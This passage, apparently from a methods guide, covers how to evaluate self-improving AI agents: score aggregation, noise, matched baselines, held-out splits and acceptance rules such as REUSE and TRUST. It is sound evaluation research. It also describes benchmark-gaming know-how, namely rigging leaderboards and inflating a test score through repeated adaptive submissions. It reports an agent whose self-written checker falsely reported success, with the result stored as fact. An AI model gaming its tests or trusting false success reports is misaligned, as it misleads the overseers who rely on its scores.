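The same scores can produce different winners depending on the formula. The next table uses the Gemini 3.1 Pro results from the isolated arrangement of *AgentStream*. The fourth column shows what the average gain would be if the benchmark had 200 web-research tasks instead of 50, with the same success rates. The ranks compare only the five methods, and tied methods share the average of their places.

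| Method | Mean gain (points) | Mean normalised gain | Mean gain with 200 web tasks | Mean rank | Domains improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 2.5 | 5.3% | 5.0 | 2.92 | 4 |
| A-MEM | 2.0 | 5.9% | 6.7 | 3.08 | 2 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.3 | 9.8% | 6.9 | 3.17 | 3 |
| AutoSkill | 2.0 | −5.6% | 5.6 | 2.92 | 4 |
| Harness | 4.6 | 10.1% | 6.0 | 2.92 | 3 |

The plain mean puts Harness well ahead, mainly because it gained 16.7 points on function calling. The mean is a reasonable measure when every domain uses the same scale and a point is worth about the same in each.

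Normalising the gains brings ReasoningBank almost level with Harness. Gemini scored 90 on customer service without experience, so ReasoningBank's 5.3-point increase there counts as 53% of the possible improvement. That increase amounts to fewer than three tasks out of 50 but accounts for about 90% of ReasoningBank's total normalised gain. AutoSkill lost 6.7 points in the same domain, which made its average negative even though it improved scores in four of the six domains.

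Scores need to be normalised before averaging when their units differ, as in Continual Learning Bench, but the average can hide large differences between domains. Asawa and colleagues report normalised gains for Claude Code of 65.1% in Sales Prediction and 43.6% in Database Exploration, which leaves an average of about 9% for the other four streams.

Weighting by task count would make ReasoningBank the winner if there were 200 web-research tasks. In Continual Learning Bench, this weighting would give poker 40% of the weight and Sales Prediction 4%, because the poker stream is ten times as long. Such weights make sense only if the mix of tasks resembles the work the agent will do, but the counts often reflect how easy the tasks were to collect or how much they cost to run.

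Mean rank produces a three-way tie. It ignores the size of each difference, which stops one large gain from dominating the result but also lets a small difference count as much as a large one. In EvoMemBench, ReasoningBank beat A-MEM by 82 to 62 on one group of tool-use tasks and finished six places higher. On one group of household tasks, A-MEM beat ReasoningBank by 91.9 to 87.0 and also finished six places higher.

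A system's rank also depends on which other systems are compared. Across EvoMemBench's 12 groups of tool-use, web-search and household tasks, A-MEM has a slightly better mean rank than ReasoningBank, 5.2 against 5.4. But each beats the other in five groups and they tie in two, so their mean ranks would be equal if only these two were compared. A-MEM's advantage comes from where the other 14 systems' scores fall relative to theirs. ReasoningBank has the higher mean score, 72.8 against 71.6 unweighted and 73.6 against 70.9 when larger groups count for more.

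Some leaderboards report a mean win rate, which is the share of other systems that an agent beats in an average domain. *fev-bench* (2025) includes a proof that this always gives the same order as mean rank, provided that ties count as half a win. With *M* systems,

mean win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (*M* − 1)

A mean rank of 4 among 16 systems is equivalent to a win rate of 80%, so publishing both adds no evidence about which system is best.

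Win rates are harder to manipulate than plain means. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 when models were ranked by plain mean and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate. A plausible reason is that a large margin on one dataset raises the mean but earns no more wins than a small margin.

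Counting improved domains is the easiest measure to understand, but also the crudest. ACE and AutoSkill come first in the table with four improved domains each, but each method improved by only 0.7 points in one of those domains, which is about a third of a task.

### How far "multi-domain" supports a general claim

Testing in several domains can show that a method is useful for more than one kind of task, but it is much weaker evidence about untested domains. With GPT-5.4, A-MEM's score changes across six domains ranged from −6.7 to +26.0 points. Even if those domains were a random sample of everything an agent might do, a standard 95% interval for the average change would run from about −7 to +17 points. Adding more tasks to the same six domains would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between domains.

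Benchmark domains aren't a random sample of ordinary work. Continual Learning Bench requires shared structure, which makes sense in a test of whether an agent can learn, but doesn't show how often ordinary work has such structure. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that six domains do not fully represent real-world continual learning.

Researchers also favour work that is easy to grade. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with US occupations. The benchmarks concentrated on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management and 0.3% involved legal work, although the study estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. A language model classified the examples, and it and two human annotators agreed about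 90% of the time on a sample checked by hand.

Large benchmarks were not necessarily broad. GDPval, with 220 tasks, covered 48% of the study's work domains, whereas WorkArena covered 26% with 16,833.

This bias matters particularly for self-improving agents, because work that a computer can grade often also gives the agent clear feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. A manager may not know for months whether a decision was good, and a lawyer may never find out whether a different argument would have won. Gains from quick, clear feedback may not carry over to those jobs. A paper claiming that a method "improves agents across domains" should therefore list the domains and the feedback the agent received in each.

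### One headline number or several

Anyone choosing between agents has to weigh the domains against each other, and a published formula at least makes the weighting visible. Asawa and colleagues combine their six streams to produce a single ranking. Without an agreed overall score, every developer can advertise the domain in which its agent did best. Averaging also reduces the effect of chance. If the scores in six domains vary independently with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of their average is about 41% as large.

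The objection to any single number is that it depends on a choice of how to combine results, which many readers won't notice. *Position* (2026) illustrates this with HELM Lite, a leaderboard that compares 54 models on ten sets of tasks. None of the top five models by average is in the top five by weakest result. Someone who needs an agent for creative suggestions might reasonably prefer the average, while someone who can't tolerate a serious failure in any area should look at the weakest result.

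Combining very different abilities can also produce a score that describes none of them. On EvoLink-Bench, Prime Agent with GPT-6.1 Terra scored 85.9 on facts and rules and 37.2 on skills. A combined score in that evaluation would give facts and rules 56% of the weight only because they have more turns, so Chen and colleagues keep the two scores separate.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of machine learning on tabular data, publishes its leaderboard under several formulas, including average rank and a normalised score, so readers can see whether the winner depends on the formula. Developers may quote whichever formula favours them, so the evaluator should name the main one before seeing any results.

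Under that condition, an overall number is useful as long as each domain's score appears beside it. Adding the range obtained by leaving out one domain at a time takes little space. For GPT-5.4 with A-MEM in the interleaved arrangement, the entry would be "+4.7 points, or between +0.4 and +6.9 with one domain left out".

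## Separating learning from chance and extra effort

Leaving out one domain at a time shows where a gain came from, but not whether an agent that learned nothing would have gained just as much. An unchanged agent can score higher on a second test because language models don't always respond to the same task in the same way. Setting a hosted model's temperature (its randomness control) to zero doesn't fully prevent this variation. An agent can also do better because it had more time, attempts or text to work with.

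### How much an unchanged agent's score moves

*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents mainly on fixing bugs in short Python functions. An agent practises on 80 tasks over three rounds. After each round, a simplified version of ACE, GEPA or ExpeL reads the records of the agent's work and proposes new text for the agent's context. The evaluators keep the new text only if the agent's score on 20 validation tasks doesn't fall. The agent is tested on 40 held-out tasks, each worth 2.5 points, before practising and again after each round.

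An unchanged agent goes through the same schedule without any updates, so it takes the same test four times. The *noise band* is the gap between its highest and lowest scores. These are the results for the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, where the seed is a number that sets the order of the practice tasks:

| Score of the unchanged agent (%) | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 67.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
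| Second test | 67.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Third test | 65.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Last test | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| Last minus first (points) | −7.5 | −2.5 | −10.0 |
| Noise band (points) | 7.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

In this benchmark, a gain is the last score minus the first. A method's *excess* is its gain minus the unchanged agent's gain on the same seed. Li and colleagues count the excess as improvement only if it is larger than the noise band.

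On seed 42, ACE gained 12.5 points while the unchanged agent lost 7.5. The excess is 20 points, far outside the band of 7.5.

On seed 44, none of ACE's changes passed the validation check, so the "ACE" agent was still the original agent. Its final score equaled its starting score, but the comparison agent happened to lose 10 points, which gave ACE an excess of 10. This was within the band of 12.5, so it correctly did not count as improvement. If the ACE agent had solved two more tasks by luck, its excess would have been 15, which is above the band.

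Seven of the nine DeepSeek results (three methods on three seeds) exceeded their bands, but only three of 15 comparable results for the models GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M2.5 did. No method exceeded its band on every seed of all three models. DeepSeek had no positive excess larger than its band in the benchmark's two other tests, which cover office work and questions about a manufacturer's data.

### Does subtracting an unchanged run remove error?

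Subtracting one run from another removes only the errors that both runs share. The gain from the first test to the last already cancels out differences in task difficulty, because both tests use the same 40 tasks. Matching the seeds doesn't help either, because the seed only reorders the practice tasks, which have no effect on an unchanged agent, and doesn't control the hosted model's randomness.

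If the remaining errors are independent, their variances add. If one test score has a standard deviation of σ, a gain has a standard deviation of √2 × σ because it uses two scores, and an excess has one of 2σ because it uses four. The 12 unchanged DeepSeek scores in the table have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a method that teaches the agent nothing would produce excesses with a standard deviation of about 8 points. By the usual 95% standard, a single excess would have to be at least about 16 points to be distinguished from chance. Only two of the nine excesses are that large, and both are 20 points.

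Subtracting the unchanged agent's result does help when something affects both runs in the same way, such as a change to the hosted model during the experiment. The results show signs of such an effect. In the coding test, the unchanged agent's last score was its lowest on all three seeds. In the office test, its score rose by 10, 7.5 and 15 points, an average of 10.8. The three methods gained an average of 10.3 points there, so without the unchanged agent for comparison, all of them would have appeared to work. Evaluators should test the changed and unchanged agents at about the same time, so that any such effect is more likely to be the same for both.

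The noise band is a poor threshold, partly because it is a range, and a range tends to grow as the evaluator adds tests. With normally distributed scores, the average range is about 2.1 standard deviations for four tests, 2.5 for six and 3.1 for ten. When Li and colleagues tested the unchanged agent twice more on one office seed, the band widened from 7.5 to 12.5 points. An evaluator who runs more tests to measure noise therefore tends to set a higher threshold for the same method. Estimating the standard deviation avoids this problem because more tests make the estimate more precise without tending to widen it.

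The band and the excess also depend on the same four scores. On seed 42, the unchanged agent lost 7.5 points and its band was 7.5, so a method that gained just one task would have had an excess above the band. On GLM's seed 43, the unchanged agent gained 7.5 points and its band was also 7.5, so a method had to gain more than 15 points for its excess to be above the band.

If scores vary independently and normally, a useless method will exceed its band about one time in six, or two or three times in 15 attempts. The three successes for GLM and MiniMax are therefore no evidence of learning. On DeepSeek's three seeds the threshold was lower, and about three of nine useless methods would have exceeded it. Seven of the nine tested methods did, which suggests that some helped. The size of the improvement is less certain, because 6.7 points of the 11.1-point average excess came from the unchanged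 agent getting worse and only 4.4 from the methods' own gains.

Comparing final scores directly can be more informative. Li and colleagues excluded any run whose first score differed from the unchanged agent's by 10 points or more. Among the excluded runs, ExpeL with GLM rose from 5% to 72.5%, with an excess of 70 points, and GEPA with MiniMax rose from 27.5% to 72.5%, with an excess of 45. The unchanged GLM agent had also scored 72.5% on its first test, so ExpeL only recovered from a bad start. The unchanged MiniMax agent never scored above 40% on that seed, so GEPA's 10-point disadvantage at the start cannot explain its result, which may be the largest real improvement in the experiment.

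An evaluator could compare each final score with the average of all 12 unchanged scores. For DeepSeek, that difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, roughly half that of an excess.

### Bootstrap intervals and repeated runs

Testing an unchanged agent repeatedly on the same tasks doesn't show whether a gain would hold on other tasks, or whether the improvement process would work as well a second time. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies these two uncertainties separately. Its method rewrites an agent's harness over many rounds, limiting the number of edits per round and the extra computation they can add. It improves the harness on one benchmark in each of three domains, then tests it on other benchmarks.

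They use a *paired bootstrap* for the uncertainty about tasks. The original and improved harnesses attempt the same set of tasks. A program then draws as many tasks as the set contains, at random and allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two harnesses on the tasks drawn. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The program draws whole tasks instead of single attempts because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

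The whole improvement process was run a second time from the same original harness to gauge the uncertainty in the process itself. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with gains and intervals from the first run.

| Benchmark | Gain (95% interval) | Original harness | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, used for the improvement | 6.0 (4.3 to 9.3) | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.0) | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
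| APEX-Agents, professional work | 3.7 (1.4 to 7.5) | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| Frontier-Eng, engineering design | 4.3 (1.1 to 12.1) | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

The two runs differed by at most 1.8 points on any benchmark, and both beat the original harness on every benchmark. This is better evidence than a single run with a narrow bootstrap interval, because the bootstrap treats the improved harness as fixed and doesn't account for how another run might have turned out. It also doesn't account for anything that affects a whole test at once, such as a slow server. However, both runs are compared with the same baseline score on each benchmark, so a baseline that was low by chance would inflate both gains.

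The interval for SWE-bench Verified looks too optimistic. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a gain of 1.8 points is nine tasks. If each harness attempted every task once, the interval would be narrowest with nine newly solved tasks and none lost, and the bootstrap would then give about 0.8 to 3.0. The published interval starts higher, at 1.1, and extends to 4.0. Anyone relying on its lower end should recalculate it from the results for each task.

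Repeated runs don't always agree this closely. In *SEAR* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues have agents learn to control robots, mostly in simulation. Three runs of Claude Opus 5 with the same setup scored 4.6%, 15.5% and 23.6%. In the worst run, the agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The program reported success on 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved the program's result as a fact, so the mistake carried over to every later session.

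Retesting the finished agent from that run would have produced low scores with little variation. Only a new run from an empty memory could have shown that the result was unusual. Agents that build on their own earlier conclusions without rechecking them are the most exposed to this problem.

### Giving an agent that learns nothing the same budget

An agent that solves a task 40% of the time has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). If a reliable test can pick out the successful attempt, the agent can reach 78% without memory. A self-improving agent that reaches 70% after three attempts at each task has therefore done worse than simple repetition.

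*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares four ways to use the same computing budget: making independent attempts, revising earlier attempts, improving one harness for all tasks, and improving a separate harness for each task. If independent attempts do as well as an improved harness, the evaluator has no evidence that the harness changes were worth making.

Wang and colleagues split an agent's advantage over repeated attempts into two parts. They give an agent one long session on each task, or three fresh attempts with a third of the time each, from which they keep the one with the best validation score. They also run long sessions in which the agent inherits a library of code and notes from earlier tasks. The total advantage is then

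(long session − best of three) + (long session with library − long session)

The first part is the value of a longer session and the second is the value of experience from earlier tasks. On RoboLab, the hardest group of simulated tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | Best of three | One long session | Long session with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
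| Kimi K3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |

More than half of Kimi K3's apparent 45.5-point gain over repeated attempts came from the longer session. The short attempts lasted 40 minutes, but the model took a median of 88 minutes to achieve its first success, and it submitted a control program in only 10% of the short attempts. The best of three short attempts is therefore a weak baseline for this model, and the 21.8 points gained from the library are a better estimate of what it learned from earlier tasks. In the runs where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, its first success took a median of 21 minutes, well within a short attempt. Three short attempts were therefore a fairer baseline for it, and they beat both kinds of long session.

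Even with equal budgets, an evaluator who looks only at tasks the agent used to fail will see improvement that isn't there. Wang and colleagues took 276 model-task combinations in which two runs without a library had failed completely. Runs with a library had some success on 32.5% of them, compared with 22.5% for a third run without one. More than two-thirds of the apparent gains would therefore probably have happened without the library, and the difference of 10 percentage points is a fairer measure of its contribution.

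A learning agent can stay within a limit on one measure of effort, such as time, and still use more tokens, attempts or calls to the model than the agent it is compared with. The harness that Xia and colleagues produced for professional work used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, 55% more than the original harness, and they acknowledge that some of its gain came from this extra computation. More tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the process without their limits used 3.80 million and did worse on new benchmarks. But the original harness was not tested with the same number of tokens, for example by allowing it a second attempt, so we don't know how well it would have done with them.

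### Related, unrelated and shuffled experience

An agent with notes from earlier tasks has a longer prompt and has already practised using its tools. Either could change its score even if the notes contain nothing useful for the next task. Evaluators can test for these effects by giving the agent notes from unrelated work.

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from chance and extra effort in the game Minecraft. An agent practises on one set of tasks and saves what it has learned. The evaluators freeze the saved material, reset the game world and empty the agent's inventory, so it can't benefit from a tool it made earlier. The agent then attempts a new task in one of four conditions: with no experience, or with experience of related tasks, unrelated tasks, or the related tasks in shuffled order. The table shows the average share of steps completed over five seeds.

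| New task | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with a different wood | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Making a wooden tool | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Making a stone tool | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The first row shows why one control is not enough. Related experience seems to double the score compared with unrelated experience, but the agent scores just as well with no experience. A better explanation than learning is that the unrelated notes hurt the agent's performance, or that the difference was due to chance.

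Song and colleagues also subtract the average of the unrelated and shuffled scores from the related score. The difference is +0.05 for wood crafting and zero for both tools, and all the 95% intervals for this comparison include zero. Without one seed, the wood crafting average falls from +0.05 to −0.19.

These intervals don't show that experience is useless. The one for wood crafting runs from −0.72 to +0.82, which is compatible with almost any effect. Given how much the five seeds differed, detecting a true effect of 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 76 seeds. The intervals for the tools are much narrower, but most agents failed so early that they had little chance to use what they had learned.

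Averaging the two controls also mixes different questions. The control with unrelated experience tests whether the content of the notes matters, while the one with shuffled experience tests whether the order of practice matters. If order is unimportant, agents should learn just as much from shuffled practice, and subtracting that control's score will hide real learning. In this experiment, agents in the shuffled condition never completed a practice task, probably because they lacked the materials that earlier tasks would have provided. Shuffling therefore changed more than the order of practice, because it left the agents with no successes to learn from. It's clearer to report each comparison separately.

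The amount of computation also differed between conditions. All conditions had the same number of steps in the game, but agents practising for the stone tool called the language model an average of 24.8 times in the related-tasks condition and about 16 times in the other two. This difference would have made a positive result harder to interpret.

Researchers can also test the content of an agent's saved experience by replacing it with another agent's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Since the model and the time limit were the same, Wang and colleagues could attribute the difference to the libraries' contents.

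### When measures of learning disagree

A correct answer may come from a model's training instead of its experience. This is a particular risk in AstronautBench, since the models may already know about the game Outer Wilds. Yu and Tian therefore ask the agent 164 questions about the game world after each episode and require it to cite the recorded images that support each answer. Two language models judge whether each answer is correct and whether the images support it. The table shows the results for an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same model as the judge.

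| Measure | After episode 3 | After episode 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34 | 44 |
| Correct answers with supporting evidence | 21 | 26 |
| Clues found in the game | 9 | 9 |
| Places reached | 44 | 57 |
| Notes in memory | 618 | 1,046 |

The agent appears to have stopped improving after episode 3 if we count clues, but to have kept learning quickly if we count notes. Its correct answers rose by 10, but only half of that increase had supporting evidence. Twelve of the 21 answers that became correct after episode 3 cited only earlier episodes, so the agent was often making better use of old evidence instead of finding more.

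The benchmark's combined score adds a point for a correct answer with evidence and subtracts one for a correct answer without it. Between the first and last episodes, this score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and rose from 8.5 to 9.8 with Gemini 4 Argon. The two judges almost always marked the same answers correct, so the opposite trends came from their different standards of evidence.

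Each agent ran only once. The number of correct answers fell from 40 to 38 between episodes 5 and 6, although the agent never deletes a note, so differences of two or three answers may well be due to chance. The rise from 24 correct answers after the first episode to 44 after the last is much harder to attribute to chance. Asking the agent the same questions several times with its memory frozen would show how much the number varies without new experience.

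An evaluator who measures many things and reports whichever one rose will often find an improvement. If an agent has not changed, five independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 23% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant. This is another reason to name the main measure in advance.

### Choosing tasks, runs and controls

Li and colleagues require at least 20 held-out tasks and three seeds, which is too few to detect most realistic improvements. The following procedure calculates both numbers from the size of the improvement and the amount of noise.

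1. **Decide what to detect.** Choose the main measure and the smallest improvement that would matter in practice, such as 5 points.

2. **Measure the noise.** Test the unchanged agent about ten times on the held-out tasks and calculate the standard deviation of its scores. With only four tests, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

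3. **Calculate the number of runs.** To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% level, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

 16 × (standard deviation / smallest improvement)²

One group consists of complete improvement runs, and the other consists of tests of the unchanged agent. The table assumes a standard deviation of 4 points with 40 tasks, as for DeepSeek. With 160 similar tasks, the standard deviation would fall to about 2 points.

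 | Smallest improvement | Runs per group with 40 tasks | Runs per group with 160 tasks |
 |---|---|---|
 | 3 points | 29 | 8 |
 | 5 points | 11 | 3 |
 | 10 points | 3 | 1 |

These are minimum figures. Even where the formula gives one run, evaluators should use at least three, because a single run can't show how much the improvement process varies.

4. **Check how much complete runs differ.** Start with three improvement runs from an empty memory. If their final scores vary more than the unchanged agent's, use the larger standard deviation in the formula. Extra tasks won't reduce this variation. The three Claude Opus 5 runs mentioned above had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, which would require dozens of runs to detect an improvement of 5.

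5. **Match the controls to the claim.** To claim that learning is better than trying again, give an agent without memory the same budget and let it make several attempts, each long enough to finish. To claim that the content of the experience matters, add runs with no experience and with unrelated experience. Record tokens, time, attempts and model calls for all of them.

6. **Alternate the tests.** Test the changed and unchanged agents in turn over the same days, so that a change in the hosted model affects both. Don't use the held-out scores to choose between versions of the agent, since repeated use of a test set creates a separate bias.

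7. **Set the stopping and exclusion rules in advance.** Adding runs until the result looks good makes a false positive much more likely. A run should be excluded only for a recorded fault, such as a server failure, and not because its first score was unusually low.

8. **Report an interval for the average difference.** Calculate it by resampling both runs and tasks, and publish the score of every run beside it. If the budget allows only three runs, state what they could have detected. With 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 4 points, that is an improvement of about 9 points.

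## Protecting the test while the agent improves against it

If a developer compares several versions of an agent on the same tasks and keeps the best one, that version's score will be too high because part of its lead is luck. Evaluators therefore divide the tasks into three sets. The agent learns from *practice tasks*, whose answers it may see. The developer uses *selection tasks* (called validation tasks in many papers) to decide whether to keep a change. *Held-out tasks* measure the finished agent, and no information about them goes back to the process that improves it.

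*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* points out that earlier work on automatic harness changes searched for improvements and reported results on the same benchmark. Its experiment split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for practice, 10 for selection and 34 held out for the final score. The average score of three models on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the changes.

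The paper attributes this to overfitting, but the average score on a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points even when all 89 tasks were used for both search and scoring. A gain that small would be hard to detect with 34 held-out tasks and two runs per model. Luck also strongly influenced which harness won, because there were only ten selection tasks.

A task stream can't keep the three sets apart, because every task is a test first and a lesson afterwards. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) treats the two designs as separate questions. It builds a memory from 200 ALFWorld tasks and scores the agent on 402 others, then asks separately whether performance rises along a stream. A stream gives a fair score under different rules:

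- The agent commits to its answer before it gets any feedback on that task, and only this answer counts.
- The evaluator empties the agent's memory before repeating the stream, because notes from one run would give away answers in the next.
- The developer settles the harness and its settings on other streams. Someone who runs a stream 20 times and adjusts the memory after each run is using it as a selection set, even if every single run follows the other rules.

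### Why repeated use misleads

Suppose a process tests 20 independent, useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each change is tested at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false acceptance below 5%.

Many improvement processes have no such safeguard. Trace Evolution Bench keeps any change that doesn't lower the validation score, so a useless change has a better than even chance of being kept. Picking the best of several candidates also inflates the score. If eight equally good versions have scores that vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score will be about 5.7 points too high on average.

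The Bonferroni correction assumes that nobody used the test results to design the changes, and it can fail badly when someone did. For example, a program could submit 101 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions and receive a score for each set. If it reverses every set that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote across the sets, the combined answers will score about 60% on this test. The program would still get only 50% on new questions.

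A score of 60% on 1,000 questions is more than six standard errors above chance, so it would easily pass a significance test corrected for 102 submissions. The calculation fails because the program built its final answers from the test's own results. A self-improving agent can do something similar without trying, by keeping changes that happened to suit the selection tasks and building on them.

### How REUSE works

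*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) presents REUSE, a rule for accepting changes when testing on the same tasks throughout a run. It corrects for three sources of error: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and designing later candidates based on earlier results.

REUSE handles the last of these by limiting the improvement process's feedback from the evaluation tasks to whether each change was accepted, with no scores. With one candidate per round, there are 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) possible histories of acceptances and rejections before round 20. Once the development data and the process's random choices are fixed, each history leads to one candidate, so a correction that covers every possible history also covers the one that occurs.

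The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the run, draw *n* evaluation tasks at random from the kind of work that matters, and choose an error rate α for the whole run.
2. In each round, let the process propose *K* candidates, using its development data and the earlier decisions.
3. Run each candidate and the current agent on all the evaluation tasks. Count the tasks that only one of them solves (*M*) and how many of those the candidate wins.
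4. Calculate the probability of at least that many heads in *M* tosses of a fair coin.
5. Accept a candidate only if this probability is no more than half of the round's error budget. If several pass, take the one with the largest gain.
6. Return only the decision to the process.

In round *t*, after *p* accepted changes, the error budget for each candidate is

δ = α × wₜ × vₚ / (C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

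with wₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) and vₚ = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances among the earlier rounds. Kᵖ counts which candidate could have won each of those rounds, and one more factor of *K* covers the choice in the current round. The weights wₜ and vₚ spread the error rate over all rounds and all numbers of acceptances, so the budgets for every candidate in every possible history add up to no more than α. Half of each budget pays for the coin-toss test, and the rest pays for a lower bound on the agent's total improvement.

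Suppose α is 5%, each round tests one candidate, and the candidate's results differ from the current agent's on 30 tasks. In the first round, the candidate must win at least 23 of the 30. In round 20, after three acceptances, the threshold is about three in a billion and the candidate must win all 30.

In return, REUSE guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that every change accepted during the run is a true improvement. This guarantee is much stronger than a 5% error rate for each change, but it depends on two assumptions.

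REUSE assumes, among other things, that the evaluation tasks are independent random draws from the target work and had no influence on the starting agent or its development data. This assumption fails if the model saw the tasks in training, or if the tasks are bug reports from one codebase and the claim is about software repair in general. Tasks in a stateful run aren't independent either, so REUSE can compare saved versions of an agent but can't certify the score of a stream.

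The other assumption is that the process learns nothing about the evaluation tasks except the decisions. A score left in a readable log file would violate this assumption, as would a developer who looks at the scores and then changes the agent's instructions.

### What the guarantee costs

The price of this guarantee is that REUSE misses small improvements. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is roughly

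√(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two agents get different results. The table assumes that *d* is 20%, α is 5% and there is one candidate per round.

| Evaluation tasks | Round 1 | Round 20, after three acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | No improvement can pass |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

With 100 tasks, the two agents would differ on about 20, and even winning all of those wouldn't be enough in round 20. Many agent benchmarks have closer to 100 tasks than 2,000. Claude Opus 5 cost about $6 per task on Continual Learning Exam, and at that rate, testing a single candidate on 2,000 tasks would cost about $12,000.

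Much of this strictness seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold-based rules, the required evidence must grow at about the same rate. Otherwise, a process that receives only accept-or-reject decisions can accumulate changes that score well by chance and eventually force a false acceptance. Their proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't settle the question for pass/fail tasks.

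An evaluator who only wants to know how good the finished agent is can let the process use the selection tasks without limit, then score the finished agent once on untouched held-out tasks. This takes fewer resources than REUSE, and the score needs no correction for the search. REUSE is more useful when each accepted change has to be sound, for example because the agent is already serving customers.

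### Testing the acceptance rules

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on improving a program that predicts forest cover from map data, a much simpler problem than most agent work. In each of 200 rounds, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. Each change was accepted or rejected using 2,000 evaluation examples. The researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples and counted it as false if it brought no improvement. The table gives the totals over 30 runs and the average final improvement.

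| Acceptance rule | Accepted | False | Final improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best positive gain | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni correction | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE appears to avoid false acceptances without losing performance, but unlike the other rules, it first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples. In ten further runs with the same settings, only about four candidates per run were tested on the evaluation examples. When Sun and colleagues instead tested the most promising candidate in every round, REUSE accepted only 30 changes in 30 runs, fewer than the Bonferroni rule. REUSE's strong final result is therefore due mostly to the screening.

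The Bonferroni rule also made no false acceptances, so this experiment doesn't show that the extra correction for adaptation was necessary. A smaller experiment, with 500 development examples and looser screening, gives clearer evidence that testing the candidates is worthwhile. In ten runs, REUSE accepted 47 sound changes and rejected all nine useless ones. Without the test, the process accepted six useless changes.

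Developers may not need a guarantee about every accepted change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose TRUST in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. It instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful. They tested it with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using 200 selection tasks and 300 held-out tasks for each. Under a simple rule that accepted any change with a higher score, an average of 45.6% of accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The average final gain was 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simple rule. Two rules that limited the chance of any error during the run accepted almost no changes.

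TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With the parameters used in the experiment, it ensures only that, in expectation, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by 10 points or more. It also requires the evaluator to assume how strongly reuse biases the scores. In one of the six settings, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23% with an assumed bias of zero, 10% with the default value and 0% with three times the default. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to estimate the right value from data.

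### When reuse does real harm

Repeated testing often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had a Claude-based agent develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, checking each version against the same validation set. Validation results stayed close to held-out results throughout. The agent did just as well when it was told only whether a version had beaten the previous best, instead of its exact score.

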